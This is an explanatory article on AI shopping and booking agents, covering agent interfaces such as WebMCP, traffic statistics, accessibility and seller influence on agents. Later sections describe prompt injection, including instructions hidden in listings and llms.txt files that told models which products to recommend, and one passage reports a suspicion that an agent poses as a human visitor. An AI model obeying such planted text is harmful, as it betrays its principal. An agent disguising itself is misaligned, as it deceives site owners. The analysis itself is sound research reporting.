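# AI agents acting for people online: how they deal with one another and with websites built for software to read

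## What it means for an AI agent to act for a person online

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as clicking a button, calling a service or sending a message, to carry out an instruction. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs its output as commands and feeds the results back to it. In 2026, several companies offer the public agents that shop, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate bills. These agents use websites designed for people and interfaces that companies publish for software, and they sometimes deal with agents acting for someone else.

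The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal. The word comes from the law of agency, which deals with estate agents, brokers and others who act in someone else's name. A principal delegates by handing over a task together with some authority to do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent at work into four parts: the model, the "harness" (the software around the model that manages its memory, tools, passwords and approval steps), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates. The scheme leaves out people who are only affected by what the agent does. Someone who sells a pushchair to an agent is therefore not its principal, though the agent's conduct may matter a good deal to the seller.

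Zhu and Cai's scale of agent authority runs from recommending something, to taking reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly. An agent that lists three pushchairs and an agent that pays for one may well run on the same model, with different permissions.

An agent's principal is not always obvious. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that a group of MIT researchers distinguish a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes, from a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and takes from site to site. An assistant on a shop's website takes instructions from the customer, but the shop chose its design and can steer it towards the shop's own goods. The customer may never notice that the shop is at least one of the assistant's principals.

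### Chatbots, crawlers and scripts

A chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, whereas an agent carries out the task for them. Meta makes the same distinction for its own agent, Muse, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. One product can do both, as ChatGPT can either give advice on pushchairs or order one.

A crawler copies pages in bulk to build a search index or train a model. It doesn't change the pages, and no individual sent it there. "Crawlers read data; AI agents interact with it," writes Edwards (2026) in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, a summary of traffic research by the security company HUMAN. OpenAI alone runs a crawler that gathers training text (GPTBot), another that builds a search index (OAI-SearchBot), and an agent that operates websites. It also runs ChatGPT-User, which fits neither category neatly because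 it fetches pages to answer a person's question but only reads them. Edwards attributes about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN observed in 2025 to these four programs together, which is one reason to be careful with any figure for "AI traffic".

An ordinary script follows steps its programmer chose, whereas an agent receives only a goal and works out the steps as it goes. Foster (2026) draws this distinction in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A script for buying a pushchair might load one page every ten minutes, look for a number below 150 in a fixed place and send an email when it finds one. It stops working when the site moves the price to another part of the page.

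Autonomy alone does not distinguish AI agents from other automated systems. An automated trading system can run for months without anyone touching it, but it follows a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand. Foster calls this policy execution, where a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and contrasts it with policy generation, where the system composes its course of action after it receives the goal. Foster anticipates the fair objection that a trained language model is itself a fixed mathematical function, so in a sense it too executes a program. Foster replies that nobody had to list the relevant behaviours in advance or supply a model of the particular task. That seems right, but it also means that nobody could check the agent's steps beforehand.

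### Three kinds of encounter

An agent acting for a person interacts with the rest of the web in three ways, and a single task can involve all three.

An agent that uses pages made for people is called a browser agent. The harness gives the model a picture of the page, or its text and structure, and the model returns an action such as "click here" or "type this". The harness performs the action and sends back the resulting page, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. The main advantage is that the site's owner doesn't have to do anything. But the agent has to infer from layout and wording what a button will do, and Zhu and Cai point out that it remains hard to verify whether an agent using a mouse and keyboard has succeeded.

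An agent may instead call an agent interface, a part of a site that the owner publishes for agents to read or call. The agent sends a request in a set form that names an operation and its details, such as a search for pushchairs with a maximum price of 150. The site can check who is calling, reject a malformed request, keep a record and return an answer in a fixed format. *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one such interface, the Walmart Agent Gateway, which Muse can use to look for deals. *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a much smaller example, Loosemore's test site about household bin collections. Agents can report a missed bin there only through the site's API (application programming interface, a set of calls that one program offers to others). Loosemore assumes that no human uses the API, so it can require digital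 signatures from callers without inconveniencing ordinary visitors.

An agent may also deal with another principal's agent. A web page or interface offers a set of operations, but another agent has its own instructions, which may be secret, and can reject an offer or make a different one. Agents that divide up a job for the same principal are a different case, because their instructions at least come from the same source. Agents can exchange messages in common formats, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), but Zhu and Cai warn that a shared format does not establish that delegation is trustworthy. Two agents can understand each other's messages without either having evidence that the other is authorized to make a deal.

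### From Kasbah to Muse

The idea is nearly as old as the public web. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab described programs that tracked how a person handled mail and meetings and gradually took over some of the work. BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting put online in 1995, looked up the price of a music CD at several shops at once, and some of the shops blocked it. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace that Anthony Chavez and Maes presented in 1996, was the closest of these to today's agents. A buyer specified an item, a desired price, a maximum price and a deadline. The buyer's agent then approached the sellers' agents and raised its offer as the deadline neared, along a curve that the buyer had picked from a short menu. In Foster's terms this was policy execution, because the agent could haggle only in the way its designers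 had laid down.

Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila imagined something far more flexible in *The Semantic Web* (2001), an article in Scientific American. In its opening scenario, Lucy and Pete's mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the treatment details from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics near the mother's home that her insurance covers, and compares their free appointments with Lucy's and Pete's schedules. Pete dislikes the result because the clinic is across town and he would have to drive back in rush hour, so he has his own agent search again with stricter limits. Lucy's agent gives Pete's agent access credentials and the data it has already sorted. The new plan comes with a warning that Pete will have to move a few less important appointments.

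The article includes delegation, agents with different principals and the transfer of credentials. It proposed that websites publish their content with machine-readable meanings attached, so that fairly simple programs could combine it. Few sites did so in the detail that Lucy's agent would have needed. Foster writes that for two decades agent systems could reason flexibly only within narrow domains, and credits large language models with removing that limit. But Zhu and Cai recall that in the original study of WebArena, a 2023 test on working copies of websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. Later systems did much better.

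By July 2025 OpenAI was offering an agent that used its own computer to navigate websites. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. In the same month Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can read the open page, click and type. The assistant works inside the person's own browser, where the person may already be logged in to a shop or a mailbox. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

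Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, runs on a cloud computer that Meta reserves for each user. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate, and pay with a single-use card number. It keeps working after the person closes the app and asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something. The Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called it one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, and noted that agents had until then been popular mostly with programmers.

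OpenAI answered three weeks later with "dots". Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and that plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after its owner bought it. The dot notices, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

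Instinct, from the start-up Spear Street Technology, has no app of its own. People text or call it. It then uses its own phone and computer to navigate websites, fill out forms and make reservations, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Product Hunt's *Instinct* describes it as invitation-only, with early users who have cancelled subscriptions and planned a wedding through it. To do this, it accesses email, calendar, screen, audio and location, and SC Media reports that testers have raised alarms about privacy.

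Most of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the products. They establish what each agent can attempt but not how often it succeeds.

### How much agents do

The largest published figures, those for bots' share of web traffic, are the least informative. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, counted 57.5% of webpage requests as coming from bots in June 2026, the first month in which it saw more requests from bots than from people. The French firm Thales gives a figure of 53% for 2026 and says bots overtook people in 2023. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) explains the gap by saying that there is no standard measure because no single provider can see the whole web.

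A bot in these counts is any automated program. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's own account by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presents the milestone as one for "agent traffic". That is misleading, because very little of this traffic comes from agents shopping for someone. The paper reports that 52% of requests from crawlers with an identified purpose were collecting material for AI training, and that more than 36% came from crawlers that mix training with search and agent use.

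HUMAN tries to distinguish agents from other traffic. Its annual report draws on more than a quadrillion interactions observed in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% that year, roughly eightyfold, from almost nothing. It made up about 2% of the online traffic that HUMAN observed, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*. Edwards reports that 2.3% of agents' activity was on checkout pages. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) records a 14.8% rise in agent traffic in June 2026, followed by a fall in July.

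For buying, the best evidence comes from the fraud-prevention company Forter, which tracks orders across its network of merchants. It counts an order only if an agent completed it, from finding the product to paying. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Agent orders grew sixteenfold over the 90 days to November 29. The first week of that period fell just before Muse launched, and Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the latest week, so perhaps half of the later volume came from that one product.

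Agents still make only a tiny share of online purchases. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that they account for 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. Its summary attributes both shares to Forter, but they are hard to reconcile with Forter's other figures, which put the average agent order at $218 and the average direct purchase at $98. At those prices, 0.4% of orders would make up about 0.9% of the value rather than 0.2%. The shares probably describe a different set of shops or orders, and the safest reading is that agents complete well under 1% of online purchases.

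Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shops rose 91% from the year before. That figure measures visits, including those by people who follow a link from a chatbot and then pay for the goods themselves. Huxiu sensibly points out that choosing and paying are separate steps, and that AI may change how people choose without taking over payment. Counts of completed orders miss that influence. They can also miss agents that pass for human visitors, which Loosemore suspects Muse of trying to do.

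According to Forter, only 20% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which an agent and a shop exchange the details of a sale. Huxiu reports that more than 80% went through the shops' existing web pages. Most of the machine-readable web envisioned in 2001 still doesn't exist, and agents mostly use the pages that people use.

### The pushchair errand

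Suppose that on Monday evening a person tells an agent to buy a used pushchair for at most $150, delivered by Friday. Companies advertise agents for tasks like this. *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (Kantra, 2026) illustrates Muse with a request to authorise the purchase of a stroller. The agent finds two candidates. A shop has a refurbished pushchair for $140, plus $20 for delivery. A private seller on a second-hand marketplace is asking $165, including delivery, and is also using an agent to negotiate.

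The errand can go wrong at six points.

- The agent may misread the listing. The photograph might show a rain cover that the seller means to keep, or the delivery charge might appear only on the last page. Someone may also have planted a sentence in the description for agents to take as an instruction.
- The marketplace cannot easily tell who is asking. An agent that browses, logs in and pays may be working for a real customer or for a thief with a stolen card, and Edwards notes that the behaviour is the same in both cases.
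- The agent may overstep its permission. Does $150 include delivery? If it does, the shop's pushchair is $10 too expensive, and the buyer never said. Staying within the limit is not enough either, since a doll's pushchair for $30 would satisfy every word of the instruction.
- The site may refuse to let the agent in, even though it would have welcomed the same person with the same money.
- In the bargaining, the buyer's agent might reveal that it can go up to $150. The seller's agent then has little reason to accept $135.
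- The pushchair may turn up on Saturday with a cracked wheel. The buyer never saw the listing, and the seller never saw the offer. Someone has to bear the loss, and besides those two there are the marketplace and the companies that made the two agents.

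## How websites are made readable and usable for agents

The agent running the pushchair errand first has to understand a web page. A site is legible to an agent if software can reliably find, interpret and use its content and the actions it offers. The agent has to read the content, such as the price and whether the rain cover is included. It also has to discover which actions are available, such as searching or filtering by condition, then perform them and check that they worked.

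A site can do well at one of these and badly at another. A café that publishes its menu as text and takes bookings only by phone is easy to read, but most agents couldn't reserve a table there. A shop may have a search box that any agent recognises but a delivery calendar that few can operate.

### How a browser agent perceives a page

The simplest way for an agent to look at a page is to take a screenshot. This shows layout, colour and pictures, but not where links lead, and it covers only the part of the page on the screen.

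The agent can also read the page's code. A browser turns the HTML it receives into the DOM (document object model), a tree of every heading, box, link and image on the page. The DOM includes link addresses and text further down the page. It is also very long, and much of it is nested boxes used only for layout.

The accessibility tree is a condensed version of the DOM that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Each entry has a role, a name and sometimes a state, for example "button, Add to basket, disabled". The browser works these out from the HTML, and developers can add to them or override them with ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of attributes that don't change how the page looks.

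Companies use different mixtures of sources to let agents read web pages. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic's Computer Use works mainly from screenshots, while Microsoft preferred accessibility data for its browser automation standard. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent combines all three sources. It looks for ARIA labels and roles first and uses visible text where there are none.

The search marketing company WordLift reports in *Can AI Agents Actually Use Your Website?* that several tools didn't use an actual browser in their "browser" mode. They only fetched text, and they couldn't run JavaScript, keep cookies or submit a form.

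Agents can understand a page better by combining sources, such as the DOM and a screenshot, because each leaves things out. *Build agent-friendly websites*, on Google's developer site web.dev, gives the example of a plain box that a developer has turned into a button with styling and JavaScript. The box looks like any other in the DOM, while the screenshot shows a button but not what a click would do. An agent that compares the two can work out that the box is clickable. If the button shows only a picture of a basket and has no name in the accessibility tree, the agent still has to guess what it does.

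Agents may also miss things that people would notice. In the *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) experiment, agents ignored purely visual calls to action and never scrolled down more than two screens, so they would have missed a delivery charge at the bottom of a long page. Those agents ran on models that are now well over a year old, and newer agents may scroll further.

Merj, a web consultancy, began testing such weaknesses in November 2025. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes 100 purpose-built tests, followed by tests on live websites, with several models and repeated runs. Merj set the task and started each session, but the agent chose its own steps. The researchers recorded what the agent did, whether the intended change happened and where the sequence of steps failed.

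In one test, Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels, which are invisible on the page but read aloud by screen readers, and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs, which suggests that it trusted the hidden label more than the visible word. A sighted person would have had no trouble, but a blind person using a screen reader would have heard the wrong names. Merj planted the fault, so the test doesn't show how often real sites have it.

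Site owners rarely hear about such failures. A customer who can't add an item to the basket may complain, but an agent usually just tells its user it couldn't finish. Zecchini points out that an agent that retries a form eleven times may look like one unusually persistent person in the site's statistics.

Zecchini mainly concludes that a large and commercially important group of failures comes from faults that accessibility specialists already know how to fix: poor structure, missing names, unclear states and missing feedback. Zecchini also argues that public benchmarks and readiness scanners can't show whether agents can complete the important tasks on a particular site. This argument favours a firm that has built its own monitoring method, but it is hard to dispute. For example, Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* describes an automatic check for agent-facing standards,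 which a site could pass even if no agent could complete its checkout.

### Interfaces published for agents

Site owners can also give agents something other than the page. The least they can do is to make the content easier to read.

An llms.txt file sits at a fixed address on a website and lists the site's most important pages with short descriptions. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2024. specification.website's *Agent readiness* still classes it as "emerging". In 2025, John Mueller of Google remarked that no AI service he knew of had said it used the file.

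Sites can also offer their pages in Markdown, plain text with a few symbols for headings, links and lists. A program specifies this version when it requests the page, so the model doesn't have to process the menus, scripts and layout code. Cloudflare's *From ranking to recommended* lists clean Markdown among the basics that most sites lack.

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org in 2011 as a shared vocabulary for labelling facts. A shop can add a block of code that identifies 140 as the price, US dollars as the currency and "refurbished" as the condition. Search engines have used such labels for years, but the labels don't always reach an AI model. WordLift put valid product data on a page and found that several tools deleted every script block, including the product data, before the model received the page.

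NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in May 2025, lets an agent query a website in ordinary language. For example, an agent might send "used pushchairs under $150" and receive a list of matching items with schema.org labels. Microsoft's launch partners included Shopify and Tripadvisor, which shows that companies were interested in NLWeb but doesn't show that it is being used.

Unlike any of these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, lets an agent buy things. The site's owner runs a server alongside the website, and the agent asks it for a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. The agent picks a tool, sends the inputs and receives a result. MCP Playground notes that any agent that knows the server's address can use it, even on a schedule with nobody present. OpenAI and Google have also adopted MCP, making it the best established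 way of connecting agents to software. It is much less common for public websites to offer it to visiting agents, a use that specification.website also calls "emerging".

WebMCP borrows the form of MCP's tools but puts them inside the web page. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* explains how it works:

1. The page's own JavaScript registers each tool with the browser, giving a name, a description, a list of inputs and the function to run.
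2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers.
3. The agent requests one and supplies inputs in the required format.
4. The browser runs the function inside the page.
5. The function returns its result to the agent.

A WebMCP function runs in the open page, so it uses the person's existing login and basket, and the person can watch. But the tools disappear when the person closes the tab, so an agent that works without a browser can't use WebMCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* therefore recommends that sites offer both.

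### The pushchair search, done twice

Suppose the buyer gives the order on Monday, December 7, 2026, and the agent starts with the shop. A browser agent might proceed like this:

1. It opens the home page, finds a cookie notice in the way and dismisses it.
2. It finds a search box in the accessibility tree, types "pushchair" and presses Enter.
3. It gets 48 results and sets the filter for condition to "refurbished".
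4. It tries the price slider, which consists of unnamed boxes. It drags the handle, takes another screenshot and sees that the limit is now $113. It tries again.
5. It opens the page of a refurbished pushchair for $140, which doesn't mention delivery.
6. It adds the pushchair to the basket, enters the buyer's postcode and learns that delivery costs $20 and takes until Thursday.

Each step requires at least one more look at the page and one more decision by the model. Some mistakes are easy to miss. If the agent had left the slider at $113, it would simply have seen fewer pushchairs.

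Now suppose that the shop has registered a WebMCP tool named `search_products`. The agent calls it once:

```
search_products({
  query: "pushchair",
  condition: ["used", "refurbished"],
  max_price: 150,
  postcode: "10027",
  deliver_by: "2026-12-11"
})
```

The reply contains the facts that took six steps to collect:

```
[
  { name: "Refurbished pushchair", price: 140,
    delivery: 20, total: 160, arrives: "2026-12-10" },
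  { name: "Doll's pushchair, used", price: 30,
    delivery: 5, total: 35, arrives: "2026-12-09" }
]
```

The agent no longer has to struggle with the slider, and it learns the delivery charge at once. But in this shop `max_price` applies only to the item, so a pushchair that costs $160 in total passes a limit of 150. The doll's pushchair meets every condition. The tool has only the inputs that the shop thought to include, so if the buyer wants a pushchair that fits in a small car, the agent may have to go back to reading pages.

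### How far WebMCP has got

WebMCP is still a draft. Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that it comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, and isn't on the W3C's standards track. Its editors have changed it repeatedly, and code for early versions no longer works.

The table shows where WebMCP ran in early November 2026, according to the *WebMCP* guide. An origin trial lets websites test an unfinished browser feature with ordinary visitors. The guide lists Safari's position as under discussion, but *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that the Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June.

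| Browser or agent | WebMCP in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Origin trial since version 149 |
| Edge | Origin trial since version 150 |
| Brave | Experimental |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported |
| Firefox | Mozilla still deciding |
| Safari | Opposed |

Google planned to end the trial with Chrome 156 and release WebMCP to everyone in Chrome 157, according to *Intent to Experiment*. Chrome 156 was out by the end of October, according to web.dev's *New to the web platform in October* (2026). But WebMCP's release date was only an estimate, and Chrome for Developers (2026) still described WebMCP that month as under discussion and subject to change.

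Several large companies have put WebMCP into products. *ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP* (nekuda, 2026) reports that OpenAI added support to ChatGPT's desktop app on August 26. Shopify, which hosts online shops, has built tools into its storefronts and checkout, and Cloudflare supports WebMCP for its customers.

There is less evidence that agents call these tools. *Incubation* (2026) records discussions by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features. In it, Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, reports that pages in the Chrome trial had registered tools about 172 million times by August. But a page registers its tools when it loads, whether or not an agent is present, so the number reflects how often people opened pages with tools. Shopify's many storefronts may account for a good part of it. Forter's order counts also suggest that agents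 still shop mostly on ordinary pages.

### What a direct call saves

Calling a tool is faster and cheaper than operating the page, although the companies that made the main measurements have a stake in WebMCP. Yoav Weiss, who worked on Shopify's tools, reports two comparisons in *Why WebMCP matters* (2026). In the first, nekuda, which sells software for managing WebMCP tools, found WebMCP 2.5 to 7.5 times faster than other ways of operating a page and up to 47 times cheaper. In the second, Shopify's checkout team found it 2.7 times faster and 58% cheaper.

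A saving of 58% means that the page required about 2.4 times as much, far less than 47 times. The saving depends on the task and on how efficiently the rival agent reads pages. Some saving is to be expected because, as Idan Levin of nekuda explained to the TAG, a browser agent has to read the page, decide, act, wait and read again, and a tool call replaces most of those rounds.

The evidence that WebMCP makes agents succeed more often is weaker. In Shopify's test, agents completed all 60 attempts with WebMCP and 56 of 60 by operating the page. If the two methods were equally reliable, all four failures would still occur with the same method about one time in eight. Since agents can already complete this checkout so often without WebMCP, the argument for a special interface rests mainly on saving time and money.

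### Rebuild the web or improve the agents

In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop training agents to cope with browsers, which suit human users, and web APIs, which suit human developers. They want researchers to help design an "agentic web interface" instead, made for agents from the start.

WebKit, the Apple-led project behind Safari, takes the opposite view. Mike Wyrzykowski, who wrote its response to WebMCP, argued that if an agent can't work out how to use a page, the page is at fault, and its owner should fix it in HTML and ARIA so that people, screen readers and agents all benefit. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes another part of the response, which says that an agent still chooses a tool by reading its description, and that the WebMCP specification itself offers "no guarantee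 that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." A false tool description, whether written by mistake or to influence the agent, can mislead it much as a false button label would.

Supporters of WebMCP have two good replies. Farolino told the TAG that Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps through functions that developers register for it. Apple chose that design even though Mac apps already have good accessibility data, which is somewhat inconsistent with its objection to WebMCP. Levin argued that if HTML became rich enough to describe every action, with its inputs, results and side effects, developers would have rebuilt WebMCP inside HTML.

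A middle way is the "declarative" version of WebMCP, in which a developer adds a few attributes to an ordinary form so that people and agents can both use it. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents a similar system, VOIX, which uses special HTML elements, and finds that developers could quickly build varied applications with it. Some TAG members want the declarative version finished first. Developers in the Chrome trial showed little interest in it, registering about 20,000 declarative tools compared with 172 million written in JavaScript. Farolino says that many tasks, such as editing a picture, don't fit into a form. Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member, has another explanation, that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript feature if they get one. Cáceres had seen an example in which a developer wrote a value's limits into the tool's description, although HTML already has attributes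 for a minimum and a maximum.

The semantic web of 2001 also depended on site owners describing their content for software. In the same year, the writer Cory Doctorow published *Metacrap*, an essay on why they wouldn't. Doctorow wrote that people lie in their descriptions to attract visitors, are too lazy or careless to keep descriptions accurate, and misjudge their own work. The essay's other objections were that no scheme of categories is neutral, that any measure changes the behaviour of those it measures, and that there is always more than one way to describe a thing. Doctorow put more trust in information that people produce without meaning to, such as the links that Google counted to rank pages.

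The semantic web's failure to spread mostly supports Doctorow's argument. The main exception is schema.org, which more than 45 million web domains used in 2024, by the project's own count. Its vocabulary was fairly simple, and search engines gave sites that used it more eye-catching results, so owners who did the work could expect more visitors.

Language models remove some of Doctorow's obstacles, though not dishonesty. Shops don't have to agree on a vocabulary when a model can match "stroller" with "pushchair". Laziness matters less if a coding agent can write the tools, and Cloudflare supplies a ready-made prompt for each readiness check that a site fails. A broken checkout tool loses sales, so the site's owner has more reason to fix it than a wrong label, which can stay on a page for years. But the owner has to notice the fault first, and Merj's work suggests that owners often don't.

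Judging by the evidence so far, shops, airlines and other businesses that earn money from agents' visits will probably build interfaces for them, and most other sites won't. An agent that can't use ordinary pages will therefore be of little use outside shopping and travel. Lù and colleagues are right that pages are clumsy for agents to use, but their remedy requires millions of site owners to build something new, while a better browser agent works on all their sites at once.

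### Who gains and who pays

A site's owner pays to build and test an interface for agents, but much of the saving goes to the agent's user or the company that runs the agent, because the model has less to process. A shop may recover its costs through extra sales, but a library or local council has less reason to build one.

Shopify's storefront tools already let agents search the catalogue, manage orders and look up store policies, so a small shop on Shopify doesn't have to write its own. A shop with a hand-built site has to write these tools or pay someone to do it, which could give small sellers another reason to move to a large platform.

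Disabled people could gain the most. Osman describes an assistant that lets Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader, search for clothes, ask about them and fill a basket by voice. This is almost the only way Watson has been able to shop for clothes independently. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports mixed results. In a study with 30 blind and low-vision people, a conversational system did better than traditional screen readers. In a three-week study with eight blind users, an agent running GPT-5 carried out 52.5% of the commands the researchers evaluated. The first system was a research prototype and GPT-5 was already an old model by then, so neither result measures the agents now on sale.

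Screen readers and agents share the accessibility tree, so better names and structure help both, but changes made for agents can also harm people who use screen readers. OpenAI has advised site owners to add ARIA labels so that ChatGPT can understand their pages. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, objects that this treats ARIA as a way to guide bots. If owners fill the labels with text for agents, blind people will have to listen to it. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, says some sites have already begun to fill labels this way. A W3C discussion paper of October 2026 warns against the practice, according to Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026). Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, thinks business spending on agents could help accessibility, harm it or make little difference.

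WebMCP might reduce the pressure on ARIA by giving site owners another way to communicate with agents. But it could also give them less reason to fix their pages. In its interim comments of October 26, the TAG warned of a "web for agents", with sites that people can no longer use in the ordinary way. Some members fear that site owners whose WebMCP tools work will stop caring about accessible HTML. The TAG had not agreed on how serious these problems are, but it wanted the developers to address them before WebMCP ships.

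People without agents may gain nothing from WebMCP. Valkhof (2026), in *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, complains that agents get a neat description of each action while people struggle with badly made forms or pay about $20 a month for a chatbot to fill them in. Valkhof, who builds tools for testing WebMCP, likes the feature but suggests that browsers show a page's tools to everyone, in a bar at the top of the window. The shop's `search_products` tool would then appear as a form with five clearly labelled fields, which the buyer could use to look for the pushchair without an agent.

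## How a site can influence the agent that reads it

Almost everything the agent on the pushchair errand learns about a pushchair comes from someone who wants to sell it. The seller writes the title, the description and the product labels. The marketplace decides the order of the results and which listings get a badge. Clear labels and well-described tools help the agent, but they also give sellers a good idea of what it reads, so they can tailor their text to it.

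Sellers can also test their listings before publishing them. Many agents run on models that anyone can rent, so a seller can try hundreds of versions of a listing on the same model overnight and publish the one it picks most often. Shops test their pages on human customers too, but that takes longer and can lose them sales.

### Four kinds of influence

Some influence is welcome. A seller who adds the pushchair's folded size may well change the agent's choice, and should. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, points out that helpful rewrites and outright attacks both work by changing the text a model reads. Martinez would tell them apart by whether the text is true, keeps its original meaning, is open about its purpose and contains no hidden instructions. Three questions, asked in order, turn this into a rough test:

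1. Does the text contain an instruction to the agent that its principal didn't give and wouldn't want? If so, it is prompt injection.
2. If not, would the principal find the same facts at the same address? If not, the site is showing agents different content.
3. If so, would the agent choose differently if someone reworded the same facts plainly? If it would, the seller is using persuasion aimed at the model's habits. Otherwise the text is accurate description.

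On a page selling a pushchair, "Folds to 60 cm" is description. "Our best-selling pushchair" is persuasion if it wins sales that stating the sales figure alone would not. A site that shows the delivery charge only to human visitors is giving agents different content, and text instructing the agent to add a warranty is prompt injection. These distinctions assume that the stated facts are true. A seller who lies about a cracked wheel is committing ordinary fraud, whether a person or an agent reads the listing.

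Some cases are harder to classify. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) found an llms.txt file on 17% of the 6,648 popular domains they could read. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. Someone who asks an agent for a good pushchair hasn't asked for a particular company's pushchair, so by the test above, an instruction to recommend that company's is prompt injection, though a mild and public kind. Every model the researchers tried did what these instructions said more often when the researchers left them in the file than when they removed them.

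Answering the second question takes some common sense, because a Markdown copy without menus differs from the page but leaves out nothing the buyer needs. Answering the third requires an experiment, because reading the listing is not enough.

### What moves a shopping agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Before each visit, they shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". An agent then picked one product. Because the labels and positions were random, the researchers could measure how each affected the agent's choice, separately from the quality of the products.

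Each of three AI models made nearly 4,000 choices. The researchers fitted a conditional logit model, which scores every product on its features and position. The higher a product's score relative to the others, the more likely the agent is to choose it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score. This multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 2.9 (e to the power of 1.06), raising a 10% chance to 24.3%. The table shows how each change affects the chance of choosing a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures in the top row are calculated from the published coefficients.

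| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

Favouring a better rating is sensible, but there was no good reason to favour the top row in this shop, where position was random. In a real shop, the top results may be there because they suit the search or because sellers paid for those places. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduces a product's chances of being chosen, but the position that comes with it can more than make up for that. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row.

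Agent interfaces don't solve this problem. Order and badges still influenced the agent when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, like one an agent might get from an API. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference.

In a second experiment, another model acted for one of the sellers. It received the page and each product's share of sales, and rewrote that seller's description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points, so a seller who can test rewrites cheaply can try several and keep one that works.

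In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such effects in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 item. "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%.

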